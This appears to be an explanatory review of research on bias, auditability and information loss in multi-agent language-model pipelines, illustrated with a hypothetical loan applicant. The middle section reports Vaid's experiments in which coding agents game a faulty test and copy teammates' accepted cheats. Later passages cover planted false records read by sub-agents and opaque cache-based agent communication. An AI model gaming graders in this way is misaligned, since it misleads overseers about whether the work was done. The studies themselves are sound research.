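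The agents' stated reasons were a poor guide to why their decisions changed. After reading the scripted answer, Qwen3-8B agents dismissed evidence about women, such as education or capital gains, that they had previously found sufficient. For men, they accepted evidence they had previously found insufficient. Some agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed their decisions.

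A bias can also persist in a group of agents after its source is removed. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a hiring panel in which four evaluators scored each résumé from 1 to 5 over five rounds, reading one another's comments between rounds. They tested it on 8,000 résumés, consisting of 40 variants of each of 200 originals, with the variants suggesting different genders and ethnicities. For two rounds, the researchers gave one evaluator a hidden instruction to favour some groups. The other evaluators' scores shifted in the same direction, and the panel stayed biased after the researchers removed the instruction. Biasing an early round affected the final score more than biasing a late one. Using a different model for each evaluator did not prevent the bias from spreading.

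Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to two patterns that also appeared in panels with no biased member. The evaluators' scores converged, and the variance between them typically fell by at least half. The panel's average also moved less and less, until the last change was at most about a fifth of the first. A panel that settles quickly will keep an early mistake. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) models a similar process mathematically and predicts that a shared bias appears once the agents' tendency to conform passes a threshold. Its experiments include debates over investment recommendations.

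These studies planted a bias or started from one, but Li, Gao and Wang (2026) planted none in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*. They asked chains of four agents to divide a probability among three people of different ages, genders and races, for example when deciding who should get a transplant. The division became more unequal along the chain, as when 60–20–20 becomes 70–20–10. The chains tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. However, the main measure is only how far a division departs from equal shares. It would rise even if the favoured person belonged to a different group each time, so it does not measure a gap in outcomes between groups. The models, such as GPT-4o, are also old by the standards of late 2026.

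### When the other components cancel a bias

Combining components can also remove bias. In one of the clearest cases, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a staged pipeline to predict whether school students would pass a course (*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*). In one version, an explanation agent summarised patterns in the data and a prediction agent then made the prediction. Another version added a conventional statistical predictor and a judge agent. The system used the statistical prediction if it agreed with the prediction agent's, and the judge decided if they disagreed.

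The researchers secretly instructed some agents to favour one gender in borderline cases. They measured the effect as the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate plus the rise in the other group's. For example, if the favoured group's rate falls from 30% to 20% and the other group's rises from 30% to 35%, the effect is 0.15. When only the prediction agent was biased towards women, the effect on the mathematics course averaged 0.205 across five models in the two-agent version. Adding the statistical predictor and the judge cut this by 74%, to 0.054.

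The protection weakened when all three agents had the instruction. For Gemini 3, the effects of biasing each agent separately were 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188, but biasing all three produced an effect of 0.366. Biasing the prediction agent created more disagreements, which went to a judge that was now also biased. Wu and colleagues present this more-than-additive effect as a general pattern, but their figures don't support that. In the same test, the joint effect was smaller than the sum for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6+. It was larger for GPT-5.4, at 0.103 against 0.070, but the difference was within the margin of error.

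Review by other agents can also reduce ordinary errors. When Ganesh and colleagues had a panel of agents review another agent's code, the overall rate of security flaws fell by up to half. But a few types of flaw became more common in the approved code, apparently because all the reviewers overlooked them.

The order of events also seems to matter. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) reports that a debate resists social bias if the agents commit to their evidence before anyone judges the transcript. Chataigner and colleagues found a compatible result in their fully connected networks, where agents were less likely to carry on with a scripted answer if they had made their own decision before it appeared.

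### Two agents screen a résumé

Changing how a screening system is put together can change which applicants pass, even when nobody adds a bias. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared two ways of screening the same 600 applications. They created the applications by pairing each of 200 job postings with three artificial résumés, one strong, one borderline and one weak.

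In the one-call procedure, a model reads the posting and the résumé together, then scores the match from the employer's side and from the candidate's. The application passes if the two scores average at least 0.75. In the two-agent procedure, one agent holds the posting and the other holds the résumé. Neither can open the other's document, so they exchange questions and answers, and a fixed rule turns their changing scores into a decision. Applications that list fewer than 10% of the required skills fail before any conversation.

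| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by one call | 200 (33.3%) | 204 (34.0%) |
| Passed by two agents | 236 (39.3%) | 213 (35.5%) |
| Passed only by one call | 6 | 15 |
| Passed only by two agents | 42 | 24 |

For Claude Opus 4.7, the two procedures' totals differ by nine, but 39 applications got different decisions. To test whether the two-agent procedure was simply more lenient, Gao and Jiang ran both procedures three times on 191 borderline applications and lowered the one-call pass mark until similar numbers passed. After this adjustment, with GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed all three one-call runs and 36 passed all three two-agent runs, but only 24 passed all six. No pass mark on the one-call score reproduced the two-agent selection. Runs of the same procedure always agreed more with each other than with runs of the other procedure.

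To test whether consistent passes would recur, Gao and Jiang took the applications that had passed all three two-agent runs, across both models, and ran them three more times. Of the 36 that the one-call procedure had also passed consistently, 34 passed every new run. Of the other 20, only 11 did. Overall, the two-agent procedure was only slightly less repeatable, with 80% of its consistent passes recurring compared with 85% for one call. The instability mostly affected people whose access depended on which procedure was used, though the evidence for this is clear only with GPT-5.5.

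An employer that had audited the one-call screen could not assume that the audit covered the two-agent version, even if both used the same model. The study can't show which procedure is better, because artificial candidates have no job performance to check. It also can't show that conversation caused the differences, since the two-agent procedure also had a different decision rule, the skills check and typically eight model calls instead of one. Gao and Jiang did no demographic analysis.

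### Honest alone, dishonest in a team

The largest behavioural change appeared in programming tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail, along with instructions not to write code to fit particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

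When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too.

Part of that jump came from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. An experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer estimate of the effect of seeing one. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and a single one raised that to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

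Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

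Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the 256-agent networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

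Because Vaid controlled what agents saw, these experiments can test whether it changed their behavior, which is harder to establish in real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged the cheating without being its original cause.

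### How close this comes to hiring and lending

None of these experiments followed applicants through successive rounds of elimination. In most, every agent judged the same case with the same information. The experiments therefore do not measure how much unfairness builds up between a résumé screen and a job offer. Galdón-Clavell's audit in Barcelona is better evidence on that, although it did not test teams of language-model agents.

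Gao and Jiang's study applies most directly, because it tests a real first step in hiring and keeps the two agents' contexts separate. Like a lender's pipeline, Wu and colleagues' design combines a statistical model with an agent that decides disputed cases, but its bias came from explicit instructions and its subjects were school students.

Chataigner and colleagues' chains resemble a lending pipeline, but each of their agents could read the full profile and so had some chance of rejecting a bad answer. The agent deciding Ana Ruiz's loan application received only a 17% risk of default, with no payslips or employer's letter to check it against. An early error might therefore do more damage there than in the experiments. However, the vendor's scorer applies a fixed formula, so another component can give it a wrong number but cannot change how it weighs that number.

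Vaid's results are the furthest from lending. A similar risk could arise if a deciding agent used a log of earlier approved decisions as a guide and copied one that broke the lender's policy, but these experiments did not test that.

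## Why can an auditor not simply combine the internal states of different components?

Because agents' stated reasons can be misleading, an auditor might prefer to look inside the components. But even an auditor who had every internal number the components computed for Ana Ruiz's application could not combine them into one explanation. Components can use different input variables, store the same information in different coordinates, and use the same word for different facts. Researchers have partial remedies for mismatched variables and coordinates, and some have built agents that pass internal states to each other directly.

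### Explanations in terms of different variables

A common way to explain a score is to divide it among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from a baseline, meaning a comparison applicant. It replaces the baseline's inputs with the real applicant's, one at a time, and records how far each replacement moves the score. Because the order of replacement matters, it averages over every possible order:

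share of input *i* = average over all orders of [score after replacing *i* − score just before replacing *i*]

Suppose the vendor's scorer compares Ruiz with an applicant who earns $2,600 a month and has a cleaner credit file.

| Income | Credit file | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ($2,600) | Baseline | 9% |
| Ruiz ($2,100) | Baseline | 11% |
| Baseline ($2,600) | Ruiz | 13% |
| Ruiz ($2,100) | Ruiz | 17% |

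Replacing income adds 2 points if it happens first and 4 if it happens second, so income's share is the average, 3. Replacing the credit file adds 4 points if it happens first and 6 if it happens second, so its share is 5. The shares always add up to the difference between the two scores, here 8 points, a property researchers call efficiency.

Suppose the lender also buys a score from a rival vendor. The rival's scorer uses the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) and attributes 4 points of Ruiz's risk to it. An auditor who wants to know how much weight this lender gives income can't add the 3 and the 4, because the ratio also depends on debt. Ignoring the 4 would also be wrong, because part of it comes from income.

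To split the 4 points between income and debt, the auditor would need the raw figures and would have to know how the rival's scorer uses the ratio. For example, if Ruiz pays $630 a month on her debts and the baseline applicant pays $520, the ratio rises from 20% to 30%. Assuming that risk rises in proportion to the ratio, replacing income and debt in both orders and averaging the results gives income 2.1 points and debt 1.9.

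The baselines also have to match. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of death. Compared with the general population, his age and sex mattered a great deal. Compared with other older men, his sex had no effect and physical activity became much more important. Both explanations are correct, but they use different baselines, so their numbers shouldn't be added together. Two vendors that both report "SHAP values" may also have calculated them differently. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) attributes the large number of competing methods to the difficulty of removing an input properly and of approximating the average.

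Explanations can differ even when a component's predictions barely change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs are strongly correlated, retraining a model from a different random starting point can reverse their ranking by importance. In its lending example, the refusal letter cites "insufficient income" under one version of the model and an excessive debt-to-income ratio under another. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) finds that grouping ages into different bands can change an explanation, and that a company could exploit this to manipulate what an auditor sees.

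Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe how such mismatches could defeat a discrimination inquiry. In one scenario, a company has 45 decision agents, and some run a version of the model from which developers have removed the postcode, so analysts can't combine SHAP values across versions. In a related hiring scenario, they recover comparable explanations for only 4,800 of 10,000 decisions. These figures are illustrative, because Nguyen and colleagues generated the threats with an AI model and had an expert review them, but didn't measure a real system.

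### Passing an explanation backwards

Explanations are easier to combine when one component's output is another's input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee designed the DeepSHAP method for cases such as when a bank buys a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. If the bank explains only its own model, an applicant learns that the two scores mattered but not what determined them. With DeepSHAP, the bank assigns each of its inputs a share of the prediction and sends each score's share to the company that produced the score. That company divides the share among its own inputs and returns the result.

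For a single baseline, the company uses this rule:

share of an input = (share of the score ÷ change in the score from the baseline) × the input's contribution to that change

In Ruiz's case, the vendor's scorer attributes 3 of the 8 points to income. The lender owns the income estimator, so it can pass those 3 points back to the payslips. If the baseline applicant has three payslips of $2,600 each, Ruiz's differ only in the third, which is $1,100 and lowers the average by $500. The third payslip therefore gets 3 ÷ (−500) × (−500) = 3 points, and the other two get nothing. This result is more useful than "insufficient income" because it identifies the month when Ruiz took leave.

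DeepSHAP still doesn't reveal the problem with the employer's letter. The document reader passed on nothing from the letter, so the letter could not have changed the score, and its correct attribution is zero. DeepSHAP can show how a pipeline used information, but not whether it should have used more.

The companies can keep their models private, but the bank must disclose how heavily it relies on each score, and the score companies must disclose which inputs they use and how much each one mattered for a particular person. They must all use the same baseline people, so each company needs data on all of those people and a way to match their records. Each company's attribution method must also satisfy efficiency, or the shares will not add up.

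Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested this on a dataset about home-equity loans. They divided its 22 variables among a simulated fraud company, a simulated credit company and a simulated bank, then explained 1,000 cases using 100 baselines. The bank's model was modestly accurate, ranking a good risk above a bad one 68% of the time. To check the explanations, they removed the five inputs with the largest shares and measured how far the prediction moved. DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods that need access to all three models, and it was several orders of magnitude faster. No real companies took part, so the test doesn't show whether they would cooperate.

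The method is also an approximation. If one of an applicant's payslips is $500 above the baseline's and another is $500 below, the average doesn't change, so the rule gives both a share of zero. Calculating Shapley values for the whole pipeline at once would usually give them opposite shares. Using many baselines makes exact cancellation rare, but the explanation can still depend on where one component ends and the next begins. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that DeepSHAP may suit debugging better than high-stakes decisions, where exact methods or simpler models may be preferable. They add that neither alternative is feasible when separate companies own the models.

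DeepSHAP also needs each component to turn a fixed list of inputs into numbers. The vendor's scorer and the income estimator do this, but an agent that reads a letter and writes a paragraph does not. Someone would first have to decide what counts as an input and how to measure a change in the paragraph.

### The same information in different coordinates

Two models can compute exactly the same function while storing their information differently, which makes it harder for an auditor to avoid these problems by reading the models' activations directly. Suppose three models each score an applicant by doubling income and adding savings, both in thousands of dollars, and the applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 1.

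| | What it stores | State | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Income, savings | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 |
| Model B | Savings, income | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 |
| Model C | Sum, difference | (4, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 7 |

A probe is a small classifier or formula that reads one property from a model's activations. An income probe built for model A reads the first number in the model's state. On model B, the same probe returns 1, which is the applicant's savings. On model C it returns 4, and no single number in that model's state is the income. Averaging the states of A and B gives (2, 2), which describes an applicant neither model processed.

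Infinitely many combinations of internal state and weights can give the same output. Write the state as *h*, the weights as *w* and the output as *w*ᵀ*h*. For any invertible matrix *M*, a model could store *Mh* and use the weights (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*, which gives the same output because *w*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*Mh* = *w*ᵀ*h*. The nonlinear steps inside a real neural network rule out many of these changes, but renumbering the units in an ordinary hidden layer always leaves the output the same, so an auditor can't tell from the outputs which arrangement a model uses.

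### How well can software translate between models?

If two models store similar information, software may be able to convert one model's states into the other's coordinates. An early technique, relative representations, describes each item by its similarity to reference items that both models have processed. Suppose the reference is an applicant with an income of 1 and no savings, stored as (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two states, and the similarity between this reference and the applicant in the table is 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 in both models. The technique fails if a model stretches some directions more than others. A model that stored savings multiplied by ten would have the state (3, 10), and with weights of (2, 0.1) it would still output 7, but the similarity would fall to 0.29.

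Model stitching, which dates from at least 2015, learns the conversion from examples instead. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of language models on the same text and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from one model's activations to the other's. On average over eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe built for a small model was about as accurate on converted activations from a larger model as a probe built for the larger model.

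Other results were weaker. When the researchers started a computation in the smaller of two Gemma 2 models and finished it in the larger, the error in predicting the next word was 39% higher than the larger model's own. Transferring the activation directions that make a model answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and poorly for others. The models in each pair came from the same family and had the same training data, and the researchers could inspect the internals of both. An auditor may have none of these advantages with a vendor's scorer.

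Translation would be easier if models naturally converged. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world despite differences in design and training data. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested this by shuffling the data to measure how much similarity would appear by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared once chance similarity was accounted for. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items are nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

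Other critics question what the remaining agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models would be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation, while *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but denies that it reflects an ultimate reality. The finding about distances matters more to an auditor, because although shared neighbours could help find similar applicants in two models, a rule such as "flag anyone within 0.2 of a known fraud case" would not carry over from one model to the other.

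*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt at translation, and it needs no matching examples. It translates embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a text. The system, vec2vec, learns from a million embeddings from each of two models, with different texts for each model. It maps both sets into a shared space and back. Training rewards translations that resemble real embeddings, return close to the original when translated back, and preserve the relationships between texts.

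The researchers then checked whether each translated embedding was closer to the correct text's embedding than to any other. On the kind of text that vec2vec had trained on, this happened for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of models. Results on other kinds of text were much less even, as the translation from a model called GTR to one called E5 illustrates:

| Type of text | Average similarity to the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first |
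|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers (as in training) | 0.83 | 84% |
| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% |
| Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |

The similarity score hardly changed, but the translation went from usually identifying the right text to almost never doing so. An auditor who checked only the average similarity would have missed the failure. One pair of models, GTE and Stella, still scored 100% on medical records, but their embeddings had already matched perfectly without any translation on the type of text used in training.

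These results are far too weak to justify an explanation of one person's refusal. Even at 82%, the auditor would match almost one applicant in five to the wrong file. Ruiz's case also requires finer distinctions than the tests did, such as whether a letter confirms that she has returned to full pay or promises that she will. Translation is more promising for finding patterns across thousands of cases, if the auditor first checks its accuracy on the lender's own documents.

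A vendor that shares embeddings instead of documents may still expose its customers' information. Jha and colleagues used translated embeddings to infer the topics of tweets and the diseases in medical records, and to recover information from emails.

### One word for two facts

Even with a perfect translation between components' internal states, an auditor would still have to account for each component's context. Suppose the document reader and the deciding agent run on the same model, so their coordinates match exactly. The reader's instructions tell it to mark an income as "verified" when the amounts it extracted match the page images. Under the lender's policy, which only the deciding agent can see, "verified" means that the employer has confirmed the income.

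Both agents can do their jobs correctly and still leave a misleading record. The reading agent marks Ruiz's $1,100 payslip as "verified" because it copied the figure accurately. The deciding agent takes "verified" to mean that her employer confirmed the income. An auditor who joins the two logs, or finds the same "verified" signal in both agents' activations, would wrongly conclude that someone had contacted the employer. A translator between the agents would not prevent this mistake, because it would preserve the word without showing that the two agents use it differently.

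This is a form of the mismatch in definitions that Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence. Different instructions are enough to cause it, even when both agents come from the same company and use the same model. To interpret either state, the auditor needs to know what the agent checked and what it checked it against. That information belongs in the records that components share.

### Agents that exchange caches instead of text

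In most teams of agents, an auditor can at least read the messages, but some newer systems remove them. As a language model reads, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. The model uses the key to determine how much weight to give that token when it processes later ones, and the value supplies the information it takes from that token. The software stores these lists in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. An agent can pass this cache to another agent instead of writing a message.

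*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system whose agents combine their internal states. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all run on the same model. Each of the first three feeds its final-layer activations back into itself for up to 80 steps, then passes its cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. Only the solver produces text. Compared with similar teams that exchanged text, this chain was 2.8% more accurate on average, and a version with specialist agents and a summariser was 4.6% more accurate. Both were about four times as fast. The agents can combine their states because they share a model and therefore a set of coordinates.

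Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, found that the raw caches of two different models lay far apart, so they trained a small network to convert the sender's cache and blend it into the receiver's. On average, this performed 3.1% to 5.4% better than communicating by text, depending on the sender, and was about 2.5 times as fast. Most of the tests used very small models and multiple-choice questions. Fu and colleagues suggest that exchanging caches could improve privacy because no explicit text passes between the models, but the lack of text is a drawback for an auditor.

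It's also unclear whether the gains come from the information in the cache. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong case. In one experiment, the sender saw four made-up names, each with a code word, and the receiver had to pick the name that matched a given code word. The researchers also tested KVComm, a 2026 system that passes on only selected layers of the cache.

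| System | Correct answers with the right cache | With another case's cache |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and receivers given the facts as text were almost always right. LatentMAS therefore transferred the facts, KVComm transferred a little, and Cache-to-Cache transferred nothing the test could detect. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version of each system and don't claim that Cache-to-Cache's reported gains are false.

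When LatentMAS's receiver was given the cache from another case, it gave the answer that fitted that case about 64% of the time. If a lender's system mixed up two applicants' caches, it could decide Ruiz's application based on the other applicant's finances, and there would be no message to show the mistake.

On ordinary test questions, which the receiver could solve alone, using the right question's cache instead of another's made almost no difference. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and tasks, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 2.8 percentage points in either direction. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. A normal cache evidently helped the receiver even when it came from a different question. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the agents exchanged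 useful reasoning.

An auditor of such a system can still read the original inputs, each agent's instructions and the final answer. LatentMAS also has a "debug mode", in which each agent writes a text alongside the cache it passes on. Zou and colleagues checked these texts on 100 mathematics problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained errors in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong.

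This shows that the text is a useful warning sign. It doesn't show that the text and the cache have the same content, since a hard problem could cause errors in both. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the planner's text includes a step for working out the cost of a doll, but the critic's text restates the plan without that step and faults the planner for neglecting the doll.

Later work offers partial safeguards. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) mentions hybrid designs that combine text with internal states to make the exchange easier to control. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that reveals whether anyone has altered a cache in transit. The watermark could help an auditor trust that a stored cache is genuine, but it would not help the auditor understand the cache.

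An auditor who can intervene at the handoff may not need to read the cache. Cheng and colleagues' approach suggests a test for a lender that used LatentMAS. The auditor would have the first agent process Ruiz's file with and without her employer's letter, then pass each cache to the deciding agent. If the decision changed in repeated runs, the letter's content must have reached the deciding agent and affected the result.

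## What is lost or hidden when an agent hands work to a sub-agent?

Ordinary text is easier for an auditor to read than a cache, but it contains only what the sending agent wrote down. In Ana Ruiz's case, information was lost because the form had no field for explanations. When one language-model agent delegates to another in free text, what is lost depends on what each agent happens to write, so it varies from run to run. OpenAI has also begun to encrypt messages between agents, which hides them from its own customers.

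### How delegation works

To delegate a task, an orchestrator writes a brief that tells the sub-agent what to do. The sub-agent usually starts with little more than the brief and its own standing instructions. It searches, opens files or runs commands in its own context, then writes a report. Usually only the report enters the orchestrator's context.

In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, the orchestrator decides how much of its own conversation to copy to a new sub-agent. While the sub-agent works, the orchestrator can send it more messages or interrupt it. Sub-agents can create their own sub-agents, and OpenAI sets no limit on how many levels deep this can go.

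A detail can disappear when the orchestrator writes the brief or when the sub-agent writes its report. Each further layer of sub-agents adds two more points where this can happen.

### Many histories can produce the same report

Ruiz's document reader reported $2,600, $2,600 and $1,100. It would have reported the same amounts in any of these cases:

| What happened | Did the reader read a letter? |
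|---|---|
| The letter explains that Ruiz took unpaid leave and has returned to full pay | Yes |
| The letter explains that her employer has permanently cut her hours | Yes |
| Ruiz uploaded no letter | No |
| Ruiz uploaded a letter, but the reader could not open the file | No |

If the four cases are equally likely, someone who has only the amounts will guess the right one a quarter of the time. A more capable model would do no better, because nothing in the report distinguishes the cases.

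The general rule is the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let *X* be the sub-agent's history, meaning everything it read and did. Let *Y* be its report, and let *Z* be whatever a later reader concludes from the report. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then:

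*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

In words, no amount of work on the report can reveal more about the history than the report already contains. The proof writes the information that *Y* and *Z* jointly give about *X* in two ways:

*I*(*X*; *Y*, *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*)

The term *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) is zero because *Z* adds nothing about *X* for someone who already knows *Y*. The term *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) cannot be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) cannot exceed *I*(*X*; *Y*).

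In Ruiz's case, four histories are equally likely, which makes two bits of uncertainty, and the amounts don't reduce it. If the form had a field for whether the reader had read a letter, the answer would supply one bit and raise the chance of guessing the right history from one in four to one in two. It still wouldn't distinguish temporary leave from a permanent cut in hours, which call for opposite loan decisions.

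The inequality does not imply that every omission is harmful. Most of what a sub-agent reads is irrelevant, and a report that repeated all of it would be useless. The inequality also stops applying once the later reader can open the original files or a complete trace, because *Z* then no longer depends on the report alone. The same reasoning applies to the brief, since a sub-agent can't act on a requirement the orchestrator left out unless it can find that requirement elsewhere.

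### Details that never reach the sub-agent

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured one such loss. In this benchmark, language models build AI agents for businesses, such as one that checks contracts against company policy. In the researchers' own set-up, an orchestrator interviews a simulated client and delegates the programming to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives the orchestrator's written instructions and the files in a shared workspace, but not the interview. The orchestrator has the name of the field, `file_data`, in which the content of any attached document will arrive. If that name is in neither the instructions nor the workspace files, the program the sub-agent writes will probably not find the document.

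The researchers checked 292 builds by seven models. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator had the field name but never passed it on, and the finished code did not use it. In one of these builds, Claude Opus 4.8 told the sub-agent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent tried three other field names, so the contract checker it built never read the contract. The checker still scored 0.37 out of 1. An auditor who had only the score would have seen a mediocre checker and might not have suspected that it was working without the document.

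The loss rate varied widely by task and model. Only three of the seven tasks used attachments, and the loss rate for those three was 23%. The contract-checking task accounted for 24 of the 29 losses, apparently because its specification had no section on input format. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each kept the name in all 18 of their attachment builds, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight of 18. Contract checkers built without the name scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for those built with it, but weaker models produced more of the builds without the name and would probably have scored lower anyway.

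Srivastava and colleagues describe their rate as a lower bound because a missing business rule or client's answer is harder to detect than a missing field name, which can be found with an exact search. They plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file, so that the orchestrator doesn't have to repeat the details. Three of the models also did the tasks in Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. There, the same agent read the specification and wrote the code, and it read the attachments in every build.

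An orchestrator can also add something false to a brief. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied orchestrators that sent factual questions to sub-agents with web access. One question was about the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 instead sent its sub-agent a question about a song of the same name by Lord Huron. The sub-agent replied 2015, the song's release year. A component audit would pass that sub-agent because it correctly answered the question it received.

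Such additions were usually right for older books, but not for books published after the models' training data ended. When GPT-5 specified in its brief what kind of work a newer book was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. Agents working alone also made wrong assumptions in their searches, but they still had the original question in their context when the results came back.

### Failures that never reach the orchestrator

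Stojanovska and colleagues asked four models about books, Nobel Prizes, economic growth and product launches. They compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator that had to delegate every search to sub-agents running the same model. In a third version, the orchestrator could delegate or answer from memory.

| | Facts from before the models' training ended | Later facts |
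|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% correct | 75% |
| Compulsory delegation | 77% | 66% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |

Failed page visits may explain part of the gap. When a website blocked a page, single agents still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the block and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the sub-agent reports it. In one case, an orchestrator told its sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The sub-agent did not report this, and further requests ran into the same block.

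These figures don't isolate the effect of the missing error message. Websites refused 13% of page visits by single agents but 17% to 20% of those by sub-agents, and the refusals may have affected different questions. The researchers tested the explanation more directly by telling sub-agents to report any page they could not open. On recent economic data, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under compulsory delegation from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it achieved alone. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 73% to 64%. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, so changes of this size could be due to chance. Requiring failure reports is sensible, but there is little evidence so far that it restores the accuracy lost through delegation.

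Sub-agents can also leave out evidence that would correct a mistaken brief. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked its sub-agent about a film. The correct book appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer.

The same lack of evidence makes it harder for an orchestrator to recognise a correct answer. One sub-agent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but its orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and overruled it. Orchestrators rarely rejected correct answers outright (0.3% or less). More often, they delegated the same question again, which they did after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about recent ones.

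### A false record among the files

Omissions matter more when someone is trying to mislead the system. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) asked agents 180 questions about fictional events, each with two possible answers. The agents had to search for the answer in a collection of files that contained both the genuine record and a false one the researchers had added. The researchers counted how often the system gave the false answer.

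| | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| The researchers' own system | 0 of 540 | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

The false records differed between the three systems, so the rows can't be compared with each other. Within each row, the most informative control is the last column, where an equally strong sub-agent also returned only a report, yet the system almost never gave the false answer. Delegation was also harmless in Claude Code and Codex when the files contained no false record. The harm appeared when a weaker sub-agent read files that contained a false record.

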